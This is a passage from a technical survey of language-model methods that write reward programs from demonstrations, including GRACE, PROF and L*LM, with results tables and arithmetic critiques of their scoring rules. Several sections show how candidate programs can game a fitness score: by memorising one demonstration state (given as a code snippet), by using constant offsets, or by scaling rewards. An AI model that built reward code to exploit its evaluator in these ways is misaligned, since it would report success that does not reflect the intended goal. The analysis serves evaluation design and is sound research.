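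Without any questions to the language model, no run found an automaton with energy as low as the correct one's within the allowed rounds. With more questions per round, the energy fell further, and many runs recovered exactly the right automaton, while others found one that behaved almost identically on this grid. Even with all the rules in the prompt, reaching a good automaton took between 5 and 15 rounds of analysing the demonstrations, so the text alone was not enough. When the solver chose the questions, withholding the drying rule made little difference. The classic L\* algorithm did worse because it sent the model many questions whose answers hardly mattered, and the model could get any of them wrong.

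This is one task on one grid. An incorrect automaton can have lower energy than the true one if it is smaller or happens to fit two demonstrations better.

#### How reliable the answers are

The researchers also tested the questions without demonstrations on the Tomita grammars, seven simple rules for sequences of zeros and ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo answered 30 questions about each rule. The share of wrong answers ranged from 3% to 100%, with a median of 33%.

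These figures are hard to interpret. The two models had identical scores on every rule, and on two rules they got all 30 yes-or-no questions wrong, when guessing would get only about 15 wrong. A flaw in how the test posed or marked its questions seems at least as likely as bad reasoning. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues also report that allowing "unsure" cut the error rate by up to 10%, but in their tables the number of wrong answers is the same with and without the option, and the unsure answers only increase the total. The grid experiment is better evidence for allowing "unsure", because the option clearly lowered the energy there. Current models would probably answer such simple questions more accurately, but no model can reliably answer a question that the description leaves open.

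In a variant directly relevant to reward programs, the model wrote a Python program to answer all the questions instead of answering each one itself. These programs never led to an adequate automaton. The researchers found that the model answered the question at hand superficially and focused on putting all its knowledge into code. In one sample, GPT-4o's prompt lists "blue, yellow" as a bad sequence, but the program returns "yes" for it because it checks only that yellow is present and red is absent. Another program rejects any sequence that contains red or lacks yellow, compares the rest with copied lists of the labelled sequences, and returns "unsure" when it finds no match. In an earlier version of the work, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Elmaaroufi and colleagues (2024) also report that asking a model to write the automaton directly gave a seemingly random structure.

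Running the program on the labelled examples would have revealed the contradiction over blue, yellow. Methods in which the model writes the whole reward depend on running every candidate on the examples and sending the failures back to the model. But the program that memorised its examples would pass this test, and only testing it on new sequences would reveal the problem.

### Matching the design to the problem

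In all these designs except Zhou and Li's, a language model supplies expectations about what people want. *Generalize and Guide* (2026) instead learns those expectations from demonstrations of other tasks. Twenty recordings of different jobs in one kitchen might show that the kitchen's owner always uses handles and closes drawers, which would make a single recording of a new job easier to interpret. Such expectations fit the person better than those of a language model trained on everybody's writing. But they require a collection of related recordings, and they will mislead the learner when the new goal differs from the old ones.

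If the language model writes the whole program, the demonstrations serve only to test it. The designs in the table give the user more control over the result, and which one is suitable depends on what the user doesn't know.

| Design | What it needs | What it returns | When to choose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketch with holes (Zhou and Li) | A partial program, constraints on its numbers, a few demonstrations, an environment for training | A readable reward program and a trained policy | You can list the events that matter but not what each is worth |
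| Form and rankings from a language model (self-alignment) | A task description, named features, a simulator with a success test | A readable reward program with tuned numbers and a trained policy | You have no demonstrations, and the final state shows how well the task went |
| Relevance masks (Masked IRL) | Demonstrations with instructions, covering many preferences, and a labelled state | A neural reward that responds to instructions | You serve many users with different preferences and do not need to read the reward |
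| Questions about sequences (L\*LM) | A task description, a fixed list of events, one or more demonstrations, a model of the environment | An automaton that accepts or rejects sequences | Success depends on the order of events, or you need to verify and combine rules |
| Expectations from other tasks (*Generalize and Guide*) | Demonstrations of several related tasks | Expectations about the goal of a new task | You have many related recordings, and a language model's general expectations fit the domain badly |

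## Having the language model write the whole reward from trajectories

In *GRACE* ("Generating Rewards As CodE"), Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026) show a language model recordings of an expert and have it write the entire reward program. The model does not start from a sketch, a mask or a fixed list of events, any of which would limit what the reward can express before anyone looks at the demonstrations. An evolutionary search then improves the program by comparing the expert's behaviour with random behaviour.

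GRACE's search resembles Eureka's, but it doesn't need a supplied fitness function or a trained policy for every candidate. It runs each candidate program on stored states and checks whether the expert's states get higher rewards than the others. This takes moments, but it doesn't show whether a program that sorts recorded states correctly will also train a good policy.

### The first programs

GRACE starts with an expert set of states $S_e$, taken from the demonstrations, and a negative set $S_n$, collected by a policy that acts at random. The language model first receives a random selection of demonstrations and instructions to write a Python class with a function that takes a state and returns a reward. It is told to work out what counts as success, reward intermediate progress, and write code that still works when objects change places. The class can also take text, such as an instruction,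 and it includes a debugging function whose output the model can read in later rounds.

Most states in a demonstration don't show the completed task. When a person opens a cabinet, the door is closed for most of the recording, and a correct reward program would give those states low rewards. GRACE therefore has an optional cleaning step, in which the language model picks out the states that solve the task and moves the rest of the demonstration to the negative set. The moved states include useful near misses, such as the hand on the handle just before the door opens. But the labels now depend on how the model interprets the recording. If it labels touching the handle as solving the task, every later score will favour programs that make the same mistake.

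### The fitness score

The score comes from AIRL, the adversarial method whose classifier contains a usable reward. This classifier, or discriminator, estimates the probability that a state came from the expert as

$$D_r(s) = \frac{\exp r(s)}{\exp r(s) + \pi(a \mid s)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy under comparison takes the recorded action. A higher reward moves the estimate towards 1. The fitness of a reward program $r$ is

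$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_e}\big[\log D_r(s)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{s \in S_n}\big[\log\big(1 - D_r(s)\big)\big],$$

so a program scores well if it gives high rewards to expert states and low ones to negative states.

Suppose each set has one state and the action probability is always 0.5. If a program assigns a reward of 2 to the expert state and −1 to the negative state, their probabilities of coming from the expert are 0.94 and 0.42. The program's fitness is $\log 0.94 + \log 0.58$, or about −0.62. A second program assigns −4 to the negative state, which lowers that state's probability to 0.04 and raises the fitness to about −0.10.

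Both terms are logarithms of numbers below 1, so the fitness is always below zero. Yet Sapora and colleagues report that it reaches 1.0, which they say means that every expert state gets a higher reward than every negative one. This value must therefore be a ranking accuracy, and their plots label it as accuracy. Both programs in the example have perfect ranking accuracy, although their fitness differs.

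The two measures differ because fitness depends on the size of the rewards as well as their order. Multiplying the first program's rewards by ten raises its fitness from −0.62 to about −0.0001, although the order of the states and the best policy stay the same. Once a program separates the two sets, the search can keep raising its fitness by scaling up the rewards, without capturing the goal any better. Averaging can also hide a serious fault. A reward of 100 on just one of 1,000 negative states lowers the fitness by only about 0.1, even if a policy trained on the program would go straight to that state.

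### Mutation and selection

GRACE makes each new candidate by revising a parent drawn from the population with probability proportional to $\exp f(r)$. If the population were the two programs above, GRACE would draw the first with probability 0.37 and the second with 0.63. The preference for higher scores is mild. A program that doesn't separate the two sets can score as high as −1.39, so a perfect program is only about four times as likely as that one to become a parent. Ideas from weaker programs can therefore still reach new candidates.

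The language model receives the parent's source code, a sample of the states that the parent scored wrongly, and the reward it gave each one, with an instruction to write a new version that fixes these errors. The prompt can also contain an expert trajectory, information about the environment and the output of the debugging function. In one example for BabyAI, a set of small grid worlds, the first program used the wrong number for the colour yellow. By the tenth round, the program used the correct number and also recognised boxes.

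GRACE scores the new programs together with the old ones and keeps the best. The reported settings are GPT-4o, a population of 20, and 100 generations, which implies about 2,000 candidates, compared with Eureka's 400.

### Adding the learner's own behaviour

After each search, GRACE trains a policy on the best program for a limited number of steps. It then adds the policy's trajectories to the negative set and resumes the search. It repeats this process $M$ times, dividing the training budget equally among the rounds.

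For example, suppose the expert states in the cabinet task have the hand at the handle and the door open. One program gives 2 when the hand is at the handle and −4 otherwise, while another gives 2 only when the door is open. Both have a fitness of −0.10 against random movements that never reach the handle. But a policy trained on the first program will wait at the handle without opening the door. If such states come to make up half of the negative set, the first program's fitness falls to −1.46, while the second stays at −0.10 and becomes about four times as likely to be chosen as a parent.

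Any contrast set drawn from the learner eventually includes good behavior labeled as bad. Once the learner behaves just like the expert, even the correct program scores at most −1.39. In the experiments that used learner data, GRACE revised the reward only when its fitness on the new trajectories was low. Low fitness can mean that the learner has found a loophole or that training has succeeded. In the second case, the language model would receive good states as examples of errors to fix. Telling the two cases apart requires separate evidence of how well the policy is doing.

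In two of its three test domains, GRACE ran with $M = 1$, so its search used no learner data. Sapora and colleagues chose AIRL's loss to get rewards that transfer to new settings. But AIRL takes its negative examples from a learner that keeps improving until the classifier can hardly distinguish it from the expert. With a fixed set of recordings, the same loss only measures how well a program classifies them.

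### Reshaping a reward that is hard to learn from

A program can classify every recorded state correctly and still be hard to train on, like the first cabinet reward, which gave nothing until the door opened. When a policy trained on a high-scoring program does badly, GRACE shows the language model full demonstrations with the current reward for each state. The model then rewrites the program so that the reward rises steadily throughout a demonstration. In OpenTwoDoors, a BabyAI level in which the agent must open two doors in the right order, policies trained on the first program got stuck. Policies trained on later versions learned faster and succeeded much more often.

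Only the trained policy's behaviour shows whether this step is needed, so someone must watch the policy or measure its success. A steadily rising reward can also bring back the fault of the robot that stays at the handle, because a policy can keep earning reward by stopping just short of the goal. The programs that Sapora and colleagues print for BabyAI and Android avoid this by giving 100 for success and less than 1 for any other state. Episodes last at most 100 steps, so stalling always earns less than succeeding.

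### Where the recordings came from

Sapora and colleagues present GRACE as a way to recover rewards from human demonstrations, but people supplied the demonstrations in only one of the three domains.

| | BabyAI | MuJoCo | Android |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Small grid worlds with keys, balls, boxes and doors | Simulated bodies that learn to move | Timer and stopwatch in a phone's Clock app |
| Demonstrator | A bot that solves each level optimally | An expert policy | People using phones |
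| Negative examples | An untrained agent | Random behaviour, then the learner's | Recordings of people using other apps |
| Rounds of learner data | None | 10 | None |

Sapora and colleagues give few details about the expert for MuJoCo, a physics simulator, but it was almost certainly a trained policy, since people can't easily steer a simulated ant joint by joint. Bots and trained policies behave more consistently than people, without habits, hesitation or detours, so their demonstrations fit the assumption that the demonstrator is roughly optimal.

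GRACE also receives more text than the phrase "from demonstrations alone" suggests. In BabyAI, Sapora and colleagues evolved a separate reward for each level and one to be shared across levels. The shared reward takes a language goal along with the state. They mention no such goal for the single-level rewards, though their prompts provide for one. The Android recordings come with instructions such as "set a timer 6 hours from now", and the program for timers reads the requested time from the instruction. When the task is given in text, the demonstrations mainly have to show how success appears in the data, rather than what the task was.

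### Twenty levels of BabyAI

Each BabyAI state is a grid of numbers that encode the type, colour and condition of the contents of each cell. The reward program reads this grid, and the language model also gets a picture of it when writing the program. For each level, GRACE learned from eight demonstrations and eight negative trajectories, and Sapora and colleagues kept the rest of about 1,000 trajectories for testing. Episodes end on success, so they counted only the last state of each demonstration as an expert state. This gave each level only eight expert states, which the environment's stopping rule had labelled as successes. The last frame of a home recording can be used in the same way only if the recording stops when the task succeeds.

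They then trained policies on the recovered rewards, on the environment's ground-truth reward, and with GAIL, whose classifier learned from 2,000 demonstrations per level. The table gives success rates for selected levels, with averages over all 20 calculated from the published results.

| Level | Ground-truth reward | GAIL | GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 1.00 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
| OpenDoorLoc | 0.39 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
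| GoToDoor | 0.74 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Pickup | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 0.79 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| SortColors (new) | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Average of all 20 levels | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| One reward shared across levels | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.92 |

GRACE beat GAIL on 16 levels and tied on four, using a tiny fraction of GAIL's demonstrations. With only eight demonstrations, GAIL's success rate was near zero on most levels. But GRACE also had better inputs. Its programs read exact positions and colours, while GAIL's reward came from a small vision-language model given images of the grid. Comparing GRACE with a classifier trained on the same positions and colours would have shown how much of the gap comes from using code.

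GRACE did better than the ground-truth reward on seven levels, equally well on nine and worse on four. It can do better because the ground-truth reward is zero until the agent succeeds, while GRACE's programs also reward progress. The large gains on OpenDoorLoc and GoToDoor therefore show that the recovered rewards are easier to learn from, not that they describe the goal better than the ground truth, which defines success in these tests.

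#### The three new levels

Language models have probably been trained on code for the public BabyAI levels, so GPT-4o may have recalled some rewards instead of inferring them. Sapora and colleagues designed three new levels to check for this. In PlaceBetween, the agent must put one object between two others. In OpenMatchingDoor, it must open the door that matches a key's colour, and in SortColors, it must swap two balls between rooms.

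Even policies trained on the ground-truth reward almost never succeeded on PlaceBetween and SortColors, so a policy's failure on these levels can't show whether GRACE found the right goal. The same problem affects six of the 20 public levels, where training on the ground-truth reward led to success rates of 0.31 or less.

That leaves OpenMatchingDoor as the only informative new level, where GRACE reached a success rate of 0.35, against 0.79 with the ground-truth reward. One level is too little to show that GRACE relies on recall, and the published table doesn't show how much results vary between training runs. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the offline score. Sapora and colleagues report a ranking accuracy of 1.0 on held-out trajectories for every BabyAI level, including this one. The program therefore ranked all the recorded states correctly, yet the policy trained on it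 succeeded less than half as often as the one trained on the ground-truth reward. The program may have guided the learner badly, or misjudged states that only a trained learner reaches.

Learner data would help distinguish these explanations, but Sapora and colleagues left it out of the BabyAI experiments, saying it wasn't needed to recover the optimal reward. The result on OpenMatchingDoor makes that doubtful. They report that GRACE sometimes inferred the wrong goal on other levels too, for instance by ignoring the order of the two doors, and suggest fixing this by treating the learner's states as negative examples.

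### How many demonstrations were enough

To see how much data GRACE needs, Sapora and colleagues varied the number of trajectories in each set. They ran the search until it reached its maximum fitness on the training data, then measured average ranking accuracy on new trajectories across all 20 BabyAI levels.

| Negative trajectories | 1 demonstration | 2 demonstrations | 4 demonstrations | 8 demonstrations |
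|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Demonstrations mattered much more than negative examples. With eight demonstrations, a single random trajectory as a negative example was enough to reach 0.95. With one demonstration, adding negative trajectories did not consistently help, probably because random behaviour rules out few wrong programs.

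Sapora and colleagues call the results from a single demonstration non-trivial, which seems generous. If accuracy is the share of expert-negative pairs that a program ranks correctly, guessing would give 0.5, and two of the four values are lower. The search had fitted all these programs to their training data as well as it could, so the low values show how easily a program can fit one recording for the wrong reason.

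BabyAI also makes it easier to learn from few recordings, because it generates a new layout for each episode. Eight demonstrations therefore show the same goal in eight different arrangements, much like moving the tile in the corridor. Eight recordings of one person at one cabinet would be consistent with many more explanations. Giving the program a language goal helps in a similar way, because the goal specifies which object counts in each arrangement.

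### Moving bodies in MuJoCo

In the MuJoCo tasks, a state is a list of numbers describing a moving body rather than a grid of named objects, and the language model has to infer what the numbers mean. GRACE had the model write a function that summarised how the expert's numbers differed from the others, using statistics such as averages, percentiles and Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread). Sapora and colleagues added learner data ten times and used about 2,000 model calls per task.

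The table gives the return under the ground-truth reward, averaged over five training runs. The results for GAIL with ten demonstrations appear only in the preprint by Sapora and colleagues.

| Reward | Hopper | Walker | Ant | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | 2212 | 2675 | 6239 | 6455 |
| GRACE with GPT-4o | 2143 | 2072 | 5707 | 5809 |
| GRACE with Qwen3-Coder-30B | 2106 | 2229 | 6085 | 5921 |
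| GAIL, 10 demonstrations | 1902 | 790 | 3871 | 4772 |
| GAIL, 200 demonstrations | 2056 | 1982 | 5521 | 6521 |
| AIRL, 200 demonstrations | 2028 | 2108 | 4308 | 6512 |

On the one-legged Hopper and the four-legged Ant, GRACE came within 10% of the ground-truth result and did slightly better than both adversarial methods, GAIL and AIRL. On the two-legged Walker, it reached 77% of the ground-truth result with GPT-4o and 83% with Qwen3-Coder-30B. The Walker runs varied widely, with standard deviations of almost 600, so it is unclear whether GRACE did better or worse than the adversarial methods on that task.

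On the Humanoid task, GAIL and AIRL both did slightly better than the ground-truth reward, while GRACE fell 8% to 10% short of it. This contradicts the general claim by Sapora and colleagues that GRACE matches or outperforms the baselines. They suspect that the language model struggles to reason about the long lists of numbers needed to describe a humanoid body. The neural networks in GAIL and AIRL can process such lists without information about what each entry means.

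Qwen3-Coder-30B did about as well as GPT-4o overall, which suggests that the method doesn't depend on one company's model. The stronger models available now may well do better than either.

MuJoCo is also the only domain in which GRACE used learner data. No MuJoCo run left this data out, so the results don't show how much the repeated training contributes.

### Timers and stopwatches on a phone

The Android experiment comes closest to learning from ordinary human behaviour. Sapora and colleagues took 28 recordings from a public dataset of people using Android phones: 12 of setting a timer, eight of starting a stopwatch and eight of pausing one. They used 80% of the recordings for the search, which leaves only about six for testing. The program reads a structured text description of the screen.

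The recovered reward reached a ranking accuracy of 1.0, but the contrast set was easy to distinguish from the demonstrations. It contained about 800 recordings from apps such as the calculator and calendar, and a program that only checked whether the Clock app was open would separate out many of them. The cleaning step can make the test harder by moving earlier screens from the same recordings into the negative set. However, the language model assigns those labels, so they can't be used to check independently whether it understood the task.

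For training, Sapora and colleagues evolved a separate reward for each of three clock tasks in AndroidWorld, a test environment that runs real phone apps. The policy was a vision-language model with three billion parameters. Its average success rate stayed between roughly 0.68 and 0.72 over 200,000 steps, whether it trained on GRACE's rewards or the ground-truth rewards. The model could apparently complete the tasks in most attempts before training, and when the success rate changes so little, even a poor reward might look like a good one. Of the three domains, the one with human recordings therefore provides the weakest evidence.

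### A library of reward functions

A reward program that covers several BabyAI levels needs functions that apply to more than one task, such as finding the agent or recognising the target. Sapora and colleagues counted how often the search created such functions and reused existing ones. The search wrote many new functions in the first ten generations and far fewer afterwards. The program made little use of a component representing the goal until the search reorganised the code around generation 30, after which many other parts of the program relied on it.

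Sapora and colleagues prompt the model to write modular code and to reuse existing functions where possible, although they describe this reuse as emerging naturally. Each new program is also a revision of an older one, so it will usually inherit functions. A stronger test would measure whether the library from some levels reduces the number of demonstrations or model calls needed for a new level.

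Policies trained on the shared reward, a single readable program covering several tasks, succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for the ground-truth reward and 31% for GAIL. The first two figures are far above the averages over the 20 separate levels, either because training on many levels at once made the difficult ones much easier or because the shared test covered mostly easy levels.

### Whether the evolution earns its cost

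GRACE's accuracy rises over the generations, but this doesn't show that evolution is the best use of the model calls. Sapora and colleagues don't compare it with generating thousands of independent programs from the original prompt and keeping the one with the highest fitness.

In other areas of program search, comparing methods by the number of tokens they use has turned out to matter. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) analysed 600 runs of three evolutionary methods on five problems in mathematics and computer systems. A revision used about six times as many tokens as an independent program, because its prompt contained earlier code that grew during the search. With the same number of tokens, and excluding programs that exploited faults in the scoring, evolution beat independent sampling by 5% or less in 12 of 15 cases. In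 the other three, all on one geometry problem, it did better by 23% to 28%.

These margins are lower bounds, since the evolutionary searches were still improving when they were compared. The problems also differed from reward recovery. A GRACE revision prompt includes specific states that the parent program got wrong, which a fresh attempt from the original prompt lacks. This information could be worth the extra tokens, particularly when a program has one small fault, such as a wrong colour code. But for simple goals like reaching a red ball, many independent attempts might do just as well.

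GRACE probably uses some of its model calls to adjust numbers in the reward code. *InterEvolve* (2026), which evolves reward programs for humanoid robots that move around and handle objects, adjusts such numbers with a numerical optimiser instead, as FLORA does. It runs each version in many scenarios and accepts a revision only if it also works from new starting conditions. GRACE could also use an optimiser, since its fitness is fast to compute. However, larger rewards score better on that fitness, so the optimiser would also need a limit on their size.

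### Limits of scale and later work

Sapora and colleagues acknowledge that code is poorly suited to goals that are visible only in images, such as navigating to a cat. They also note that a program can fail completely when one of its assumptions is false, while a neural network often gets worse gradually. GRACE may gain little from very large collections of demonstrations, since each prompt can include only a few of them.

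One proposal is to let the program call existing vision models. Another is to have the language model write the overall structure and leave one difficult component to a small neural network trained on the demonstrations. The second would reduce the need for symbolic states, but part of the reward would again be a neural network, whose faults a reader can't see in the code.

The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) mentions a related system, ELEMENTAL, in which a vision-language model writes the features and inverse reinforcement learning combines them. This restricts the form of the reward more than GRACE does, but it allows the weights to be learned from the demonstrations.

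Little has been published on GRACE so far, and there seems to be no independent reproduction. Triantafyllidis, Christianos and colleagues (2026) discuss GRACE in *WATERFALL* but do not run it. They object that expert demonstrations already reveal the task, whereas an agent exploring an unfamiliar place may not know what there is to do. For example, a drawer may hide an object that nobody can write a reward about until the drawer is open.

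Triantafyllidis and colleagues' system uses neither demonstrations nor task descriptions. A vision-language model writes ten reward programs in the style of ten personas, and each program trains its own policies. The model also compares images of the resulting behaviour in pairs, in a chess-style tournament, and the best programs guide revisions of the others. They report that the system outperforms several text-based reward methods, especially when the agent can see only part of its surroundings.

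Task information in the recordings is not a drawback for someone who wants to know what the demonstrator was trying to do. Without recordings, the choice of program depends on the vision-language model's judgement of which behaviour is worthwhile, and Triantafyllidis and colleagues acknowledge that the same behaviour can fit several objectives. WATERFALL also trains policies for every candidate, which GRACE was designed to avoid.

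*RevengeBench* (2026) lets language models influence what they observe, which GRACE does not. It tests twelve models on reconstructing a game player's program from recordings of its play, and the models can design opponents that draw out revealing behaviour. The reconstructed program is a policy, so it doesn't identify the player's goal. If GRACE had a similar option, then when two reward programs fit the existing recordings equally well, the model could request a demonstration with the key in a different colour or the cabinet's drawer already shut.

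## Scoring reward programs when the true reward is unknown

A search over reward programs needs a fitness score. Eureka ranks its candidates by a measure of success, but someone who has only recordings lacks that measure and can instead compare the demonstrations with other behaviour. GRACE compares individual states, but on OpenMatchingDoor a program that ranked every recorded state correctly still trained a poor policy. Another approach adds up the rewards over each whole recording and checks that the demonstration has the highest total.

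### Learning from ranked trajectories

Ranking whole trajectories predates reward programs. In 2019, Daniel Brown and colleagues introduced T-REX, which takes demonstrations ranked by a person and trains a neural reward function to give better ones higher returns. Their follow-up, D-REX, ranks trajectories automatically. It trains a policy to imitate the demonstrator, adds increasing amounts of noise to the policy's actions, and assumes that noisier behaviour is worse.

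A policy trained on a reward that fits a ranking can outperform the demonstrator, because the reward only has to order the recorded trajectories correctly. Suppose three recordings show a robot running at 1, 2 and 3 metres per second, and someone ranks the faster ones higher. A reward equal to the robot's speed fits this ranking. If the robot can run at 4 metres per second, training on that reward will push it towards a speed that no recording shows. The same reward fails Ng and Russell's condition, because a policy that runs at 4 metres per second would earn more than the demonstrator.

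This freedom can also do harm, because a ranking gives a direction of improvement without a limit. For example, if recordings of quicker door-opening rank higher, a reward for the door's speed fits the ranking, but a robot trained on it may slam the door.

### How PROF scores a program

*PROF* (Sun, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) applies trajectory ranking to reward programs. It starts with a text description of the task and its variables, one expert trajectory, and a fixed data set of other trajectories of unknown quality, and has no simulator to train in. GPT-4o writes five programs from the description, and PROF scores each on two principles. The expert trajectory should earn at least as much reward as any trajectory in the data set, and more than copies of itself with random noise added.

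To allow for other good trajectories in the data, PROF sets a threshold slightly above the expert's return. If $R_E$ is the sum of the rewards that a program gives the expert trajectory, without discounting, the threshold is

$$\lambda = R_E + \delta\,|R_E|, \qquad \delta = 0.01.$$

With several demonstrations, $R_E$ is the lowest of their returns. PROF then makes 10,000 noisy copies of the expert trajectory by adding random numbers to the recorded observations and actions. The noise has a standard deviation equal to 5% of the variation within the recording. The last step stays unchanged because it may determine whether the attempt succeeded. The dominance score of a program is

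$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{share of data-set trajectories with } R \le \lambda \;+\; \text{share of noisy copies with } R < \lambda\big).$$

Suppose a program gives the expert a return of 10, so the threshold is 10.1. If the four trajectories in the data set earn 4, 7, 9 and 12, three are within the threshold. If 9,000 of the 10,000 noisy copies are below it, the score is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.75 + 0.9)$, or about 0.83.

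Sun and colleagues cite D-REX as a precedent for adding noise. D-REX runs its noisy clone in the environment, where a bad motor command can make the hand slip off the handle. PROF has no environment, so it adds noise to the recorded numbers instead. In a noisy copy of a cabinet-opening demonstration, the hand still reaches the handle and the door still opens, but every position jitters a little.

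The revision step uses TextGrad, a method that improves a text by having a language model criticise it and act on the criticism. PROF shows the model the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring programs and prompts it to explain why the better one was preferred. Further calls turn the explanation into suggestions and rewrite the better program. PROF adds five independent revisions to the pool, and after one or two rounds it returns the program with the highest score. Unlike GRACE, PROF doesn't show the model which examples a program misjudged, so the model's explanation is a guess and may cite a difference that didn't affect the score.

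### Testing the score by hand

A useful score should reject obviously worthless programs, and simple arithmetic can show whether it does. One example is a running task in which every trajectory lasts 1,000 steps and the expert is the fastest, averaging 5 metres per second.

A program that returns zero everywhere gives every trajectory a return of 0, and the threshold is also 0. All the trajectories in the data set pass, because their returns only have to not exceed the threshold. The noisy copies all fail, because their returns have to be strictly below it. The score is therefore 0.5.

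A program that returns 1 on every step is just as worthless here, since every policy earns 1,000. But the threshold is now 1,010, so all the other trajectories and noisy copies are below it, and the program gets a perfect score of 1. A program that returns −1 on every step also scores 1. More generally, the first program gets a perfect score whenever no trajectory in the data set is more than 1% longer than the expert's, and the second does whenever none is more than 1% shorter.

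The problem is that the tolerance grows with the size of the expert's return. Suppose a bad program gives the expert a return of 10 and a robot lying on its back a return of 50. Adding 5 to the reward at each of 1,000 steps raises these returns to 5,010 and 5,050, and the threshold to about 5,060. The program now passes, although it still scores the robot on its back higher and trains exactly the same policy. Ordinary reward functions can also include large offsets. The benchmark's own reward for a two-legged walker, for example, includes 1 for every step.

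Removing the tolerance would cause a different problem, because noise would lower the score of a correct program. Suppose a program rewards forward speed, the right goal for this task. If the speed has a standard deviation of 1 over the recording, the noise on each step has a standard deviation of 0.05. The noise mostly cancels over 1,000 steps, changing the return of 5,000 by only about 1.6 in either direction. Half the noisy copies would therefore earn slightly more than the expert, and without a tolerance the program would score about 0.75.

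A better rule would set the tolerance at 1% of the spread of returns in the data set. A constant reward has no spread, so its score would fall to 0.5. If the forward-speed program gives returns from 1,000 to 5,000, the tolerance would be 40, which is more than enough to absorb the noise. Adding an offset to a reward would no longer raise its score, because the offset doesn't change the spread.

Even with this change, the comparison with noisy copies favours some programs for reasons unrelated to the goal. Zero-mean noise does not change the average of a term such as forward speed, but it increases squared and absolute penalties on average, whatever they penalise. A program can therefore score better in the comparison by penalising changes in the height of the robot's torso, even if the demonstrator did not care about them.

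### Programs that memorise the demonstration

A more serious problem is a program that stores the demonstration and gives 1 only in exactly the same states. The expert earns 1,000, everyone else earns almost nothing, and the dominance score is 1. The program describes no goal at all, so a robot in a new situation would receive no reward. It doesn't even need to store the whole demonstration. One remembered state, here called `STEP_500`, is enough for a perfect score:

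```python
def reward(obs, action, next_obs):
    return 1 if np.array_equal(obs, STEP_500) else 0
```

Two methods that Sun and colleagues compare with PROF show roughly how well such a program would train a policy. SQIL gives a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's steps and 0 to all others. UDS keeps the true rewards on the demonstrator's steps and gives the lowest reward to the rest. Over nine running data sets, policies trained with SQIL's rewards scored a total of 372 and those trained with UDS's scored 495, compared with 725 for PROF and 467 for plain behaviour cloning. The comparison is only approximate because SQIL used a different learning algorithm.

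Held-out demonstrations are a strong guard against exact memorising. A program that rewards only the recordings it has memorised gives a new recording a return of 0, so the noisy copies of that recording are no longer below the threshold and the score falls to about 0.5. The table shows the scores of four programs in the running task under PROF's rule, under the revised tolerance, and under PROF's rule with a new demonstration of similar speed.

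| Program | PROF's rule | Tolerance based on spread | New demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 on every step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 on every step | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Exact states of the first demonstration | 1 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Forward speed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Only the program for forward speed passes all three tests. But a held-out demonstration can't reveal that a program rewards something incidental if it happens in every demonstration, such as the person shutting a drawer. PROF's experiments use a single demonstration, so none can be held out.

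Limits on program length are a weaker guard against reward programs that store states. A state in the Half Cheetah running task contains 17 numbers, so storing 1,000 states takes 17,000 numbers. PROF sets no explicit limit on program length, but it caps each response at 10,000 tokens, which would rule out storing all 1,000 states. But storing one state takes only 17 numbers, fewer than many legitimate reward programs contain.

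Language models tend to write general rules, and PROF's prompt asks for generic code. This tendency isn't reliable, since one program in L\*LM copied lists of labelled sequences. A much stronger protection is that none of PROF's prompts includes the expert trajectory, so the model can't copy it.

That protection also limits the demonstration's influence to determining which programs guide the revisions and which of the 10 or 15 candidates is selected. If the demonstrator opened the door by its handle for a reason that the task description omits, the model could propose that preference only by chance. GRACE shows the model the recordings, so the model can pick up such details, but GRACE needs held-out demonstrations to check them.

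### Results on recorded data

Sun and colleagues tested PROF on 23 data sets from D4RL, a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies from fixed data without new trials. They removed the true rewards, used PROF's program to assign a reward to each recorded step, and trained policies with IQL, an offline algorithm. Scores are scaled so that 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. The table shows the total score for each group. OTR and SEABO are earlier methods that reward steps for resembling the demonstration.

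| Source of the reward | Running (9 data sets) | Mazes (6) | Robot hand (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 692.4 | 378.0 | 116.4 |
| OTR | 675.8 | 384.0 | 122.2 |
| SEABO | 713.3 | 400.8 | 153.6 |
| PROF | 724.8 | 409.4 | 150.1 |

Policies trained on PROF's programs did better overall than those trained on the true reward. One likely reason, as with GRACE in BabyAI, is that the programs also reward progress toward the goal, while the true reward in the mazes is zero until the robot reaches it.

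PROF's lead over SEABO is less secure. One data set, Hopper medium-expert, accounts for 10.8 points of PROF's 11.5-point lead on the running tasks. It is also one of a few data sets on which Sun and colleagues adjusted the range of the rewards to improve performance. On the robot-hand tasks, they report that PROF improves on the true reward by an average of 102% and SEABO by 52%, although SEABO has the higher total score. These percentages exaggerate tiny changes. On one task, a rise from 0.1 to 0.5 counts as a 400% improvement and accounts for about half of PROF's average.

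PROF also gave good results with other language models and with less input. On three Half Cheetah data sets, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced totals within two points of GPT-4o's. When the reward programs could read states but not actions, PROF's total on the running tasks was 716.7, against 707.6 for SEABO.

A policy can also outperform the demonstrator in this setting. On one Half Cheetah data set, the best recorded trajectory scored 45.0. With PROF's reward and a different offline algorithm, TD3+BC, the trained policy reached 54.3, compared with 48.0 when it used the true reward. The ranking permits this improvement, but the direction of improvement probably came from the prompt, which includes the goal of running forward as fast as possible and the fact that the reward depends on the distance moved forward.

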